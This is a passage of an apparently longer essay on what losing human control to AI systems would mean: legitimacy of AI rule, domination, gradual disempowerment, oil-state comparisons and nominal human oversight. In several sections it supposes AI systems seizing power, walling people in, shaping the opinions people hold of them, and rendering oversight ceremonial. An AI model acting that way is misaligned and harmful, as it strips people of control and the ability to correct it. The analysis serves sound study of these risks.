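Hart described a similar case in British colonies. A colony's legislature made real laws, but the courts traced their validity to a statute of the Parliament in London. After independence, the constitution might read exactly as before, but local courts no longer accepted that the London Parliament could legislate for them. A human parliament would be in the position of a colonial legislature if the AI systems enforced its acts unless they objected. Hart noted that English courts could go on holding that the London Parliament may legislate for a former colony, which would be correct in English law but make no difference in the former colony. A human supreme court could likewise keep ruling that parliament was sovereign, but this would not stop the AI systems from refusing to enforce parliament's acts.

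Hart's two conditions don't require officials to be human. AI judges would have to treat the rules as shared standards and correct each other's departures from them, which software could do at least outwardly. Ordinary people would only have to obey. Hart conceded that a society in which only officials accepted the rules might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but he thought it would still have a legal system.

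AI systems could also rule without law by confining people physically, as fences confine sheep. Kelsen held that a norm is meaningless if it prescribes something that is bound to happen anyway. AI systems would be making law if they forbade people to enter a power station and punished those who tried, but they would have no need to forbid entry if they built a wall that nobody could climb. Physical barriers might be simpler than courts for very capable systems. People would then live under the systems' control, but there would be no effective authority because nobody would be following a directive.

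Such systems would also gain little from being seen as legitimate. Weber believed rulers needed legitimacy because they depended on clerks, soldiers and taxpayers who were willing to obey. If machines did the clerks' and soldiers' work, people could still debate whether their rulers had a right to rule, but their conclusions would no longer help keep the rulers in power or remove them.

### Could AI rule be legitimate?

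Raz's basic question in *The Problem of Authority* is what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is the most promising argument for rule by AI. On this view, someone has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. The directives must be based on those reasons, and they replace your own weighing of them. For example, everyone already has reason to pay a fair share towards things like hospitals. Hardly anyone could calculate that share, but a good tax authority can, so people should pay what it asks.

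Suppose that AI systems have run taxes, flood defences and public health for fifty years, and that fewer people have drowned, gone hungry or died of infections than under any human government. The systems coordinate millions of people better than a parliament could. Nobody elected them, but Raz didn't require authorities to be elected, and he valued democracy mainly because it leads to good decisions. A person who defied the systems' vaccination rules would seem to be making the same mistake as a driver who ignores traffic lights because he trusts his own eyes.

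The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff would have objected that people have a duty to judge for themselves what is right, and that they neglect this duty whenever they simply obey. Raz's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that a person can judge for herself that someone else is the better judge and obey for that reason.

But she needs some way of knowing it. Kirby asks in *The Service Conception* whether Raz assumed, without saying so, that people must reliably believe an authority meets his conditions. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* interprets the theory as requiring that people can know this, and criticises it for that requirement. People can often meet the requirement with human authorities. For example, anyone can look up whether a central bank has kept inflation near its target.

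*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why it would be much harder to judge how well a superintelligence governed. The system would change so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate and shape the statistics by which people judged it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about. This seems right about fine judgements but too strong about coarse ones. People would notice a famine, but they probably wouldn't notice if the system were governing half as well as it could.

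Rost also shows that the usual checks on an unelected body all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and decline to reappoint him. One of these checks can fail while the others hold, but if the gap in ability between the overseers and the body becomes too wide, they all fail together.

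An example from the philosopher Thomas Christiano suggests that passing Raz's test may not be enough to give someone authority. George hates the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He agrees because he would run it worse than anyone else and so slow production. George best acts on his own reasons by following the Nazis' instructions, yet it seems perverse to say that they have authority over him. Similarly, people might be wise to obey a hostile AI system that would kill them if they resisted, but this wouldn't give it a right to rule. Defenders of Raz can add that an authority must be trustworthy, or part of a minimally just system. Either condition would exclude the Nazis without defeating the argument for a kind and competent AI system.

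A. John Simmons offers a harder case for anyone who judges rulers by results, in which one state annexes part of another by force and then governs it justly. Many people feel that it still has no right to rule there. Perhaps they are thinking of actual annexations, which tend to be brutal. Anna Stilz, another political philosopher, thinks the annexing state's rule fails to meet people's interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. Without such institutions, in her view, much of their life can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp.

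Stilz requires that the population by and large affirm its institutions, not that everyone consent to them. People who had grown up under AI rule might well affirm it. But if the systems had also taught them and chosen their news, their affirmation would count for little, because the systems would have shaped the opinions people held of them. People's staying where they were wouldn't show consent either. Hume compared that inference to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

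Raz himself left room for a deeper objection by accepting that in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. A team of government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but he should still choose his own. Much of the dispute about AI rule therefore depends on whether a people's choice of its future is more like setting a speed limit or choosing friends. A competent system could make the first kind of decision, but even fifty years of excellent results would not justify letting it make the second.

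### Living by someone else's goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, isn't free, even though her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes. The law and customs of the time let Torvald overrule her whenever he wishes, so even her pleasures depend on his good mood. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that someone has a power to interfere with you that you don't control, whether or not they use it.

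For Pettit, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have an equal share in controlling it. People who had fully lost control would have no share, so any AI systems that ruled them would dominate them, however kindly they ruled. Like Hume's weak creatures, these people would keep their possessions by permission. Pettit's view would also answer the question that Bales's definition of domination left open, because power would be illegitimate if its subjects couldn't control it. A possible exception is AI systems that aren't agents in the relevant sense. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, so such systems, like a flood, could ruin people but not dominate them.

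Thomas Simpson (2017) objected that nobody could ever be free by this standard. Whatever protects people from a tyrant must be stronger than the tyrant, so it could become a tyrant itself. In a democracy, the other citizens provide this protection, and they could always unite against a minority. Other critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. By their measure, people might be freer under an AI system that reliably refrains from interfering than under a fickle electorate.

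Simpson makes a good point against treating domination as all or nothing. But a majority that wants to oppress a minority needs soldiers, jailers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that did all these jobs wouldn't have to persuade anyone. People would also find it hard to estimate how likely these systems were to oppress them if they couldn't follow the systems' thinking.

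Republicans, as philosophers of Pettit's school call themselves, usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by adding oversight or replacing officials. Rost points out that such reforms have nothing to fix if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. Rost raises the possibility of structural constraints so strong that a system could not interfere arbitrarily, however capable it was. People would then rely on the system's design rather than its inclinations. But if nobody could alter the design, its makers' mistakes would be permanent, as under a constitution with no amendment clause.

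### Rules that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher worries about a less dramatic kind of rule by machine, in which algorithms structure public decisions and people gradually lose track of how. His example is an Amazon warehouse. Human storekeepers group similar items together, but Amazon's "chaotic storage" algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less room and speeds up deliveries. Workers know what the system is for but can't follow what it does, so they need directions from the software to find anything.

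Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both. In his view, respecting people as equals means letting them examine the factors behind a decision that others will force on them, so knowing a system's general purpose isn't enough. He doesn't advise removing the systems, since they can catch tax cheats whom overworked officials miss and might be less biased than people.

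He explicitly set aside the possibility that AI systems might seize power for their own ends. His argument applies even more strongly to that case, because people would have no part in the main decisions. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) doubts that today's most powerful AI systems could meet even basic criteria of legitimacy, such as publicity, because they are so hard to understand. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that such standards already matter, because governments and companies now use computational systems to govern people.

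Rost distinguishes decisions that people can't understand because the workings are secret from those based on reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. *State v. Loomis* (2016) involved secrecy. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit more crimes, as long as they received warnings about its limits. A person could have understood the program's workings, but its developer withheld them as a trade secret. The difference matters because better tools for reading AI systems could reveal hidden workings, but they couldn't make reasoning beyond human comprehension understandable.

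*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply to Danaher, denies that opacity is wrong in itself. On this view, opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public. A minister who conceals her reasons, for instance, fails in her duty to answer to voters. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the same way, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. This criticism is fair, but it hardly helps the case for AI rule, because it is difficult to see how people could have a duty to obey a system that can't owe them an explanation.

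### Would everyone be equal if nobody had a say?

Many democratic theorists value an equal say whether or not it leads to good decisions. David Estlund replies to experts who want to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows exactly what you should eat still has no right to make you eat it. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can see, and that giving everyone an equal vote does this when people disagree about how to live together.

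AI rule is an awkward case for the view that undemocratic government is objectionable because it makes people unequal. If no human had any say in government, a billionaire and a cleaner would have an equal say, which no democracy has achieved. So inequality among people can't be the whole objection to AI rule. One reply is that everyone would be inferior to the AI systems. That reply would carry weight if people could be inferior to the systems in standing, and not only in ability.

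A better answer is that people can't have an equal say unless they have some say. Nobody thinks a country could honour "one person, one vote" by cancelling its elections. But this means that democrats value taking part in ruling as well as equality, and a full loss of human control rules out taking part by definition. Anyone who already cares about self-government will find this conclusive, but people who care only about results have no reason to be persuaded.

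### Membership without power

Hannah Arendt had been stateless for more than a decade when she published *The Origins of Totalitarianism* in 1951. Between the wars, European states had stripped large numbers of people of their citizenship, and other states did not want them. Declarations promised rights to every human being, but nobody would enforce those rights for people who were citizens of no state. Arendt wrote that they had lost "a place in the world which makes opinions significant and actions effective".

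Arendt suggested an odd test of whether a person was rightless, which was to ask whether he would gain by committing a crime. The police could intern or deport a stateless man whenever they liked, but if he stole something, he got a lawyer and a trial. People whom charities fed and housed were rightless too, because no law obliged anyone to keep feeding them. They might be free to say what they thought, but Arendt called this a fool's freedom, because nothing they thought mattered. She considered even slaves less completely excluded, because others needed their labour.

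People who were well fed and free to speak but had no effect on events would closely fit this description. On Arendt's view, they would be rightless even if AI systems gave them fair trials and never searched their homes. But her refugees had lost both protection and a voice. The two losses usually go together, since people without a voice have trouble keeping their protection, though AI systems could in principle protect people who had no voice. All humans would also lose their place together, whereas each refugee faced a world of citizens who still had theirs. People's opinions would still matter to their friends and families.

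The Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that someone can be a full member of a society without being able to govern. Citizenship, they say, gives someone a right to live in a place and return to it, includes them among the people for whose good the state exists, and lets them help shape the rules. Theorists tend to notice only the last of these functions, and to picture it as voting and debating. This leaves out small children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities, whom hardly anyone would want to strip of citizenship.

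Donaldson and Kymlicka extend the argument to dogs, cows and other domesticated animals. A dog can't draft a law, but she can show what she enjoys and fears, and people who know her well can interpret this and argue for rules that suit her. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose that wild animals should instead have sovereignty over their territories, where humans would mostly leave them alone. Foxes, pigeons and other animals that live among us without depending on our care would be "denizens", with a secure right to stay but fewer claims on the community and fewer duties to it.

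AI systems could in theory place people in any of these positions. People who were citizens in the sense proposed for dogs would have carers who noticed what they wanted. People treated something like a wild species would have a reserve to run as they pleased. Denizens might live in the gaps of a civilisation that tolerated them. Each position is better than that of Arendt's refugees. But Donaldson and Kymlicka are describing what humans owe animals, and no state has yet granted citizenship to cows. A group without power can have a strong claim to membership and still have to wait for those in power to recognise it.

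Donaldson and Kymlicka agree with Arendt that a member of a political community must be able to make some difference. Even in *Zoopolis*, a dog whose signals everyone ignored would not be a citizen. For Donaldson and Kymlicka, it is enough that others are willing to respond, but Arendt wanted people to act together in public as equals, which responsive carers could not provide.

### How prisoners govern themselves

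People with no say in the wider world could still elect a village council and fine each other for noise. Prisons provide some evidence of what such self-government would be like.

The sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a maximum-security prison in Trenton, New Jersey, for *The Society of Captives* (1958). The guards officially had total power, but a small number of them had to get more than a thousand men to cook, clean and work every day. Force was too clumsy for this, and the guards had few rewards to offer and few punishments much worse than ordinary prison life. So they overlooked minor offences in return for a quiet wing, and influential prisoners kept the others in line. The prisoners had a share in running the prison because the guards needed their cooperation. AI systems that could do the necessary work themselves would not have to bargain with people in this way.

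Prisoners also make rules because they need them. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek describes how those rules changed in California. While the prisons were fairly small, an unwritten convict code was enough, and men who broke it lost their reputation. As the prisons filled with strangers, prisoners could no longer rely on reputation, and gangs began enforcing the rules instead. New arrivals had to join a group, usually of their own race, which was held responsible for what they did. If a man didn't pay for his drugs, his group had to settle the debt, make him work it off or beat him. This allowed prisoners to trade with people they had no reason to trust.

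In *The Puzzle of Prison Order* (2020), Skarbek compared prisons around the world and found that prisoners do more to govern themselves where officials provide less. In San Pedro, a prison in the Bolivian capital La Paz, guards mostly stay outside the walls. Prisoners buy and sell their cells, elect leaders for each section and collect fees for repairs. In Nordic prisons, which have many staff and good living conditions, prisoners have set up very few such institutions.

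If the same pattern held under AI rule, people the systems looked after well would have little reason to go to council meetings. Lively local politics would more likely signal neglect than influence. The comparison has limits, because even San Pedro's prisoners have lawyers, visitors and a release date, and people outside prison may enjoy running a village for its own sake.

Skarbek also examined Andersonville, a Confederate camp for captured Union soldiers in the American Civil War, where prisoners had almost nothing and organised little. They did act as a government in the summer of 1864, when a gang known as the Raiders was robbing and killing other prisoners. A group of men hunted the gang down, tried its members before a jury of newly arrived prisoners, and hanged six of them. The court had effective authority inside the stockade, and many prisoners thought it had every right to act.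 The camp's commander, Henry Wirz, also permitted it and let the prisoners have wood for the gallows. The court could stop the gang's robberies and killings, but it had no power over the rations or the filthy stream the prisoners drank from, and nearly 13,000 of the camp's 45,000 prisoners died.

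## What is different when the loss is only partial?

Under apartheid, black South Africans could not vote for the parliament that governed them, but the country's mines, factories and kitchens depended on their labour. Early in 1973, tens of thousands of workers in Durban went on strike over pay, although the law did not recognise black trade unions. Employers couldn't replace them all, and many raised wages. More strikes followed, and in 1979 they forced the government to give black unions legal recognition, though the members still could not vote.

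In a partial loss of control, some people keep influence over some outcomes, usually because they can bargain, refuse or leave. That is enough for the ordinary concepts to still apply. Workers who can hold out for more pay can still negotiate a wage, even if it is low. An owner can still refuse to sell if the buyer needs the owner's consent. A government that fears its taxpayers will emigrate has a reason to treat them decently.

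In 2023, Hollywood's writers stopped work for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The strike worked because studios had no other source of good scripts.

Humans can lose control in some domains and keep it in others. Programs already place most orders on the big stock exchanges, faster than anyone can follow, but an exchange can halt trading and courts can still punish fraud. Humans can also keep some control within a domain, as when a finance minister can choose among three budgets that an AI system has drafted but could not work out a fourth.

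A partial loss of control can also affect some groups and not others. If a few officials and company heads commanded the AI systems, they would still govern and own things in the full sense. For everyone else, voting and owning things might fail almost as badly as after a full loss of control.

### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the observation that economies and states mostly give people what they want, however imperfectly. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation, so they damage themselves if they neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

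In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for work has been around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and she has the money because somebody wanted her work. If AI systems do the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and what people buy has less effect on what the economy produces.

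States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture has needed people to carry it, which has limited how harmful it could become. A cult that told all its members to die would soon have no one left to spread its beliefs, but an ideology that spread among AI systems wouldn't need living people to keep spreading.

This change can happen without anyone planning it. Firms that let AI systems decide quickly may beat firms that wait for a human to check each decision. A state that fears its rivals has a reason to automate its army, and a lonely person may prefer an AI companion that is endlessly patient. Expectations can also speed up the change. If young people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need the machines.

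Losses in one domain can also worsen losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying for rules that make replacement easier, and on advertising that makes it seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, moves the burden to the state. Citizens would then rely on the government for income when it no longer needed their taxes and was losing its other reasons to listen to them.

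### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The process can stop at either of two conditions or pass through them. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even if the economy as a whole is booming.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are richer, but direct a shrinking share of a much larger economy | Machines outbid people for land, energy and materials |
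| Culture | Human art flourishes in a corner of a mostly machine-made culture | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but voters can change little | The state treats people as a threat or a nuisance |

If people's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, they might hardly notice that the share of the economy they direct has fallen from all of it to 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence over the countries around them.

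The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment is different from the one between partial and full loss of control. A population that AI systems kept in luxury, with no influence over anything, would have lost control fully but be only relatively disempowered. Conversely, hungry people who could still bring down their government would have lost only part of their control.

### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

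Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could gradually disempower most people but probably not everyone. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money also decide which culture is profitable. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they could ask honest AI advisers where things were heading and agree to stop. Davidson accepts that all humans might lose power even if engineers had solved technical alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

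Kulveit replied that the AI systems inside an institution would serve the institution, not whoever was nominally in charge of it. Heads of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they control it. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't see what was happening and change the systems' goals. A co-author of the original paper answered that some might accept a deal in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI took over afterwards. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who accepted.

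Another reply was that people who live only on investments would depend more heavily on whoever protected their capital, even if they had plenty of it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone with no way to earn may starve.

Davidson also asked why the economy, culture and the state, which start out serving people reasonably well, wouldn't help one another continue to do so. Kulveit and colleagues show that people can use influence in one domain to do harm in another, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and attitudes. But campaigners also used laws and attitudes against tobacco. The argument therefore shows only that decline in one domain could worsen decline in the others.

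Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly complains that the feedback in such scenarios only ever makes matters worse. Societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people organise and fight back, and Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrived. This seems right about the early stages, when opponents can strike, sue and vote. It is less convincing about later ones, because Kulveit and colleagues describe how those methods stop working.

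If a small elite kept power, which Davidson thinks is more likely, that would be little comfort to anyone outside it. But it would still differ from a full loss in ways that matter, because human rulers can die, quarrel or change their minds, and may want other humans to admire them.

### Countries that live from oil

No state has yet been able to do without its people, but some depend on them less than others. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing what its people produce. If governments listen to people partly because they need them, governments with oil money should listen less.

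Early studies found less democracy in oil-rich countries. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, which could explain the result. They instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. In many of their tests, resources seemed to help democracy.

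Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and argued that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year. A handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in the developing world until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil or forced better contracts on the companies.

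The results changed at about the same time. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the producers' rate. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the gap was fivefold.

They also found a flaw in one of Haber and Menaldo's arguments. The pair had classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant states as blessed by resources or unaffected by them, largely because most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy, so resources may still have held these states back.

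In later work, oil's effect on democracy looks less uniform. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the existing studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss but varied with region and institutions. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) examined 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and saw signs of a resource curse when they didn't account for countries' existing democratic institutions. *Oil discoveries and democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, found that the effect differed between countries, and that those already fairly democratic when they struck oil avoided the damage. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, see ordinary politics continuing much as before in Guyana, which has recently found enormous reserves.

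The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the dependence claim. Since the 1970s, oil money has probably helped authoritarian governments survive when it went to them rather than to foreign companies. The main dispute is about whether dictatorships become democracies, so we learn less from it about whether established democracies would decay. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. It put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant.

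Oil states also show that people's welfare can improve greatly without their gaining control over government. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion, so he had good reason to give people benefits they would not want to risk losing. Omanis had no vote on who ruled them, but the sultan still had to consider what they might do.

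### Would income from AI work like income from oil?

In their essays "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because they get a return on it. A state that builds schools, for example, gets more productive taxpayers. If it could get its revenue from AI companies instead, and graduates could no longer find work, schools would become a cost with no return. The curse they describe is the loss of this incentive to invest in people. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

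In some ways AI would make rulers less dependent on their people than oil has. An oil state still needs engineers, clerks and police, even if it hires many of them from abroad, and AI could eventually replace these people too. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which is why Gulf governments have tried to build other industries and train their citizens to work in them. A government funded by AI would have less reason to prepare for losing its income. And if machines could detect and put down a revolt, rulers would no longer need to buy people off as Oman's sultan did.

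The comparison is weaker in other respects. Andersen and Ross found the resource curse only after governments began to capture the money themselves, but AI profits go first to private companies. A government that taxed those companies might depend on them more than it used them to rule, so company power would be as much a danger as state power. An oil exporter can also ignore customers at home because it sells to foreigners. AI companies currently sell to millions of people and businesses, whose spending comes mostly from human work, so the companies would lose sales if that work disappeared quickly.

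Timing may matter most. The countries that escaped the oil curse generally had working institutions before the money arrived. Many countries that expect large AI revenues have such institutions now, and their citizens still have the leverage to decide who owns the new wealth. They would have much less leverage later, which is an argument for settling the question early.

### Kings who kept their titles

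In the exchange with Davidson, Kulveit offered Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as an example of formal power without real power. Its predecessors collected duties from around the thirteenth century, when the king had a great deal of say over the duties and could spend the money. Today's king has neither power. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power gradually and quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the history looks more like a violent takeover. The objection is fair, but the names and ceremonies survived, and nobody could work out from them that the violence had happened.

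In *The Hollow Crown* (1987), the historian and anthropologist Nicholas Dirks described a less bloody case, that of Pudukkottai, a small kingdom in the Tamil country of south India. Its rulers sided with the British in the eighteenth-century wars and so kept their throne, under British supervision, until 1948.

Earlier kings had held the kingdom together largely by granting tax-free land, titles, emblems and the right to particular honours at temples. Soldiers, village headmen and priests who received these gifts owed the king service, and a family's rank depended partly on its closeness to him. A gift could win a follower, and the threat of losing it helped keep him loyal. Dirks describes rank, worship and government as parts of one system.

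British rule ended the local wars, so the king no longer needed soldiers. In the 1880s his own administration, under British pressure, turned many of the old grants into ordinary, lightly taxed holdings. The holders kept the land but no longer owed the king service for it. The king still held court and celebrated the royal festival of Dasara. Families still competed for titles and for precedence at the temple, but the competition no longer decided who would fight for whom. Dirks likened the remaining court ceremonies and competition to theatre.

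One king married an Australian, Molly Fink, in 1915. The British refused to recognise her as his queen or their son as his heir, and the couple soon left India. Officials still addressed him as "His Highness" in every letter, although he could not decide who would succeed him.

Indian princes lost only part of their power under the British, who had a use for them. The princes governed about two-fifths of the subcontinent more cheaply than British officials could have, and after the rebellion of 1857 the British were wary of provoking them. The princes could therefore complain, delay and ask for favours with some hope of success. If AI systems left human presidents in office for similar reasons, the presidents would have some leverage too.

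Many scholars believed that Indian kings had always been secondary figures in a society organised by religion. Dirks argued that these scholars had mistaken the arrangement left by colonial rule for the original one. Because the titles and rituals looked ancient, it was easy to assume that they had never had a larger role.

### When people approve what machines decide

People can have the final say over a decision and rarely use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could move anyone to a different group, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Researchers found that staff kept the program's choice because they were short of time, worried about what their superiors would think, or believed that the computer was more objective.

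The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system was simple sorting software meant to pay doctors faster, but nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, whatever the software was for.

A low rate of reversals doesn't prove that the reviewers are useless, though, because the rate means little unless we know how often the system errs. If the Polish program put 5 per cent of people in the wrong group, staff corrected fewer than one mistake in eight, even assuming every change they made was right. If it put only 0.5 per cent in the wrong group, staff could have corrected every mistake.

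Reviewers can also do better than these examples suggest. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores the risk to a child when someone reports possible neglect, and call screeners decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the families and were allowed to use it when deciding.

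Laws often require a human to approve automated decisions without checking whether the human can do what these screeners did. In 2022 the scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a proposal for governing AI's influence on culture, sets a stricter standard, under which oversight is meaningful only if a person has authority to override the system and documented overrides exceed a minimum rate. This would expose reviewers who approve everything, but reviewers could reach the minimum by overturning good decisions at random. A better test would be to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

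### Attempts to measure the process

*Memetic Capture* makes oversight one part of a wider index of human influence over culture. The other parts concern how much of culture AI produces, how much of their social time people spend with AI systems, and how varied AI-made culture is. The measure of variety is

*π*<sub>d</sub> = min(1, *S*<sub>AI</sub> / *S*<sub>base</sub>)

where *S*<sub>AI</sub> is the diversity of what AI systems produce, across languages, artistic traditions and values, and *S*<sub>base</sub> is the diversity of a country's human culture. A score of 1 means that AI-made culture is at least as varied as the human kind. But variety isn't influence. Machines could score 1 on this part of the index by producing stories in every language and style, even if no person had any say in them.

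The largest body of data so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came straight back for the next one. Some later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

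Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations that users sent in with feedback. The cause is unclear, since the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than average, which suggests people may not object to this sort of influence while it is happening.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both the new study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study measures something different. It counts people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values within it, and Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that even a prisoner can do this. Everyone could therefore score perfectly in a world where nobody had any influence over events. The study is useful evidence about a possible cause of disempowerment, since people with distorted beliefs will probably use their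 votes and money badly, but it doesn't measure how much influence those votes and that money still have.

### Is there a threshold?

Kulveit and colleagues write that researchers still need to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that armed forces might not notice a series of small losses until people had already ceded authority, and calls for a formal framework to define this process clearly.

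Suppose that citizens could cost their government 100 units by striking, withholding taxes and leaving the army, and that it gives way whenever a demand would cost it less than that. A new hospital costs it 10 units, and independent courts cost 40. A law that put people back into the jobs machines had taken, so that the government needed them again, would cost 70. As machines replace more people, the damage that citizens can do falls steadily:

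| Damage citizens can do | Hospital (10) | Courts (40) | Law restoring human jobs (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | No |

The point of no return comes well before citizens' influence runs out. Below the level of 70, citizens still win hospitals and court cases, so their loss of control is still partial. But they can no longer force the one change that would restore their leverage. Unless the government has some other reason to stop, machines will go on replacing them until they can't win anything.

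Real politics has no single government with a price list. Citizens may persuade officials who have nothing to fear from them, and officials may disagree with one another. There would probably be many thresholds, crossed at different times in different countries and domains, and some might be reversible. The example still suggests that a run of successful strikes and elections is weak evidence that people could change direction, and that we also need to look at what they won.

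Words such as "election", "owner" and "approval" make this harder to notice because people mostly apply them by looking at procedures. If voters mark ballots and officials count them, people call it an election. The procedure can stay the same while its effect on events shrinks to nothing, and there is no obvious point at which to stop using the word. People who grew up afterwards might suppose, like the scholars whom Dirks criticised, that elections had always been mainly ceremonial.

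Better evidence would come from cases where people wanted one thing and the systems recommended another. If people have not overruled the systems for years, they may have lost the power to, or they may have agreed with every recommendation. A ministry could find out which by occasionally rejecting a low-stakes recommendation and checking whether the rejection changed what happened.

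## What is different when the loss is temporary?

Some losses of control are temporary. Soldiers come home from captivity and governments return from exile, so lawyers have had about two thousand years to work out what happens to claims while their holders can't act on them.

### The captive's estate

Roman law regarded a citizen captured in war by an enemy state as a slave. Slaves could own nothing and had no legal family, so without an exception he would have permanently lost his house and his authority over his children. Under a rule called postliminium, he regained this authority and most of his other rights if he came home. Gaius writes in *The Four Commentaries of Gaius*, a second-century textbook, that a captive father's authority "remains in abeyance" while he is held.

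If a captured father died in captivity, his children became independent, but Gaius wasn't sure whether this happened on the day he died or the day he was captured. Later jurists settled on the day of capture. They extended a fiction from a statute of about 81 BC, which upheld captives' wills by pretending that they had died when captured, while still free. They also treated a man who came home as though he had never been away.

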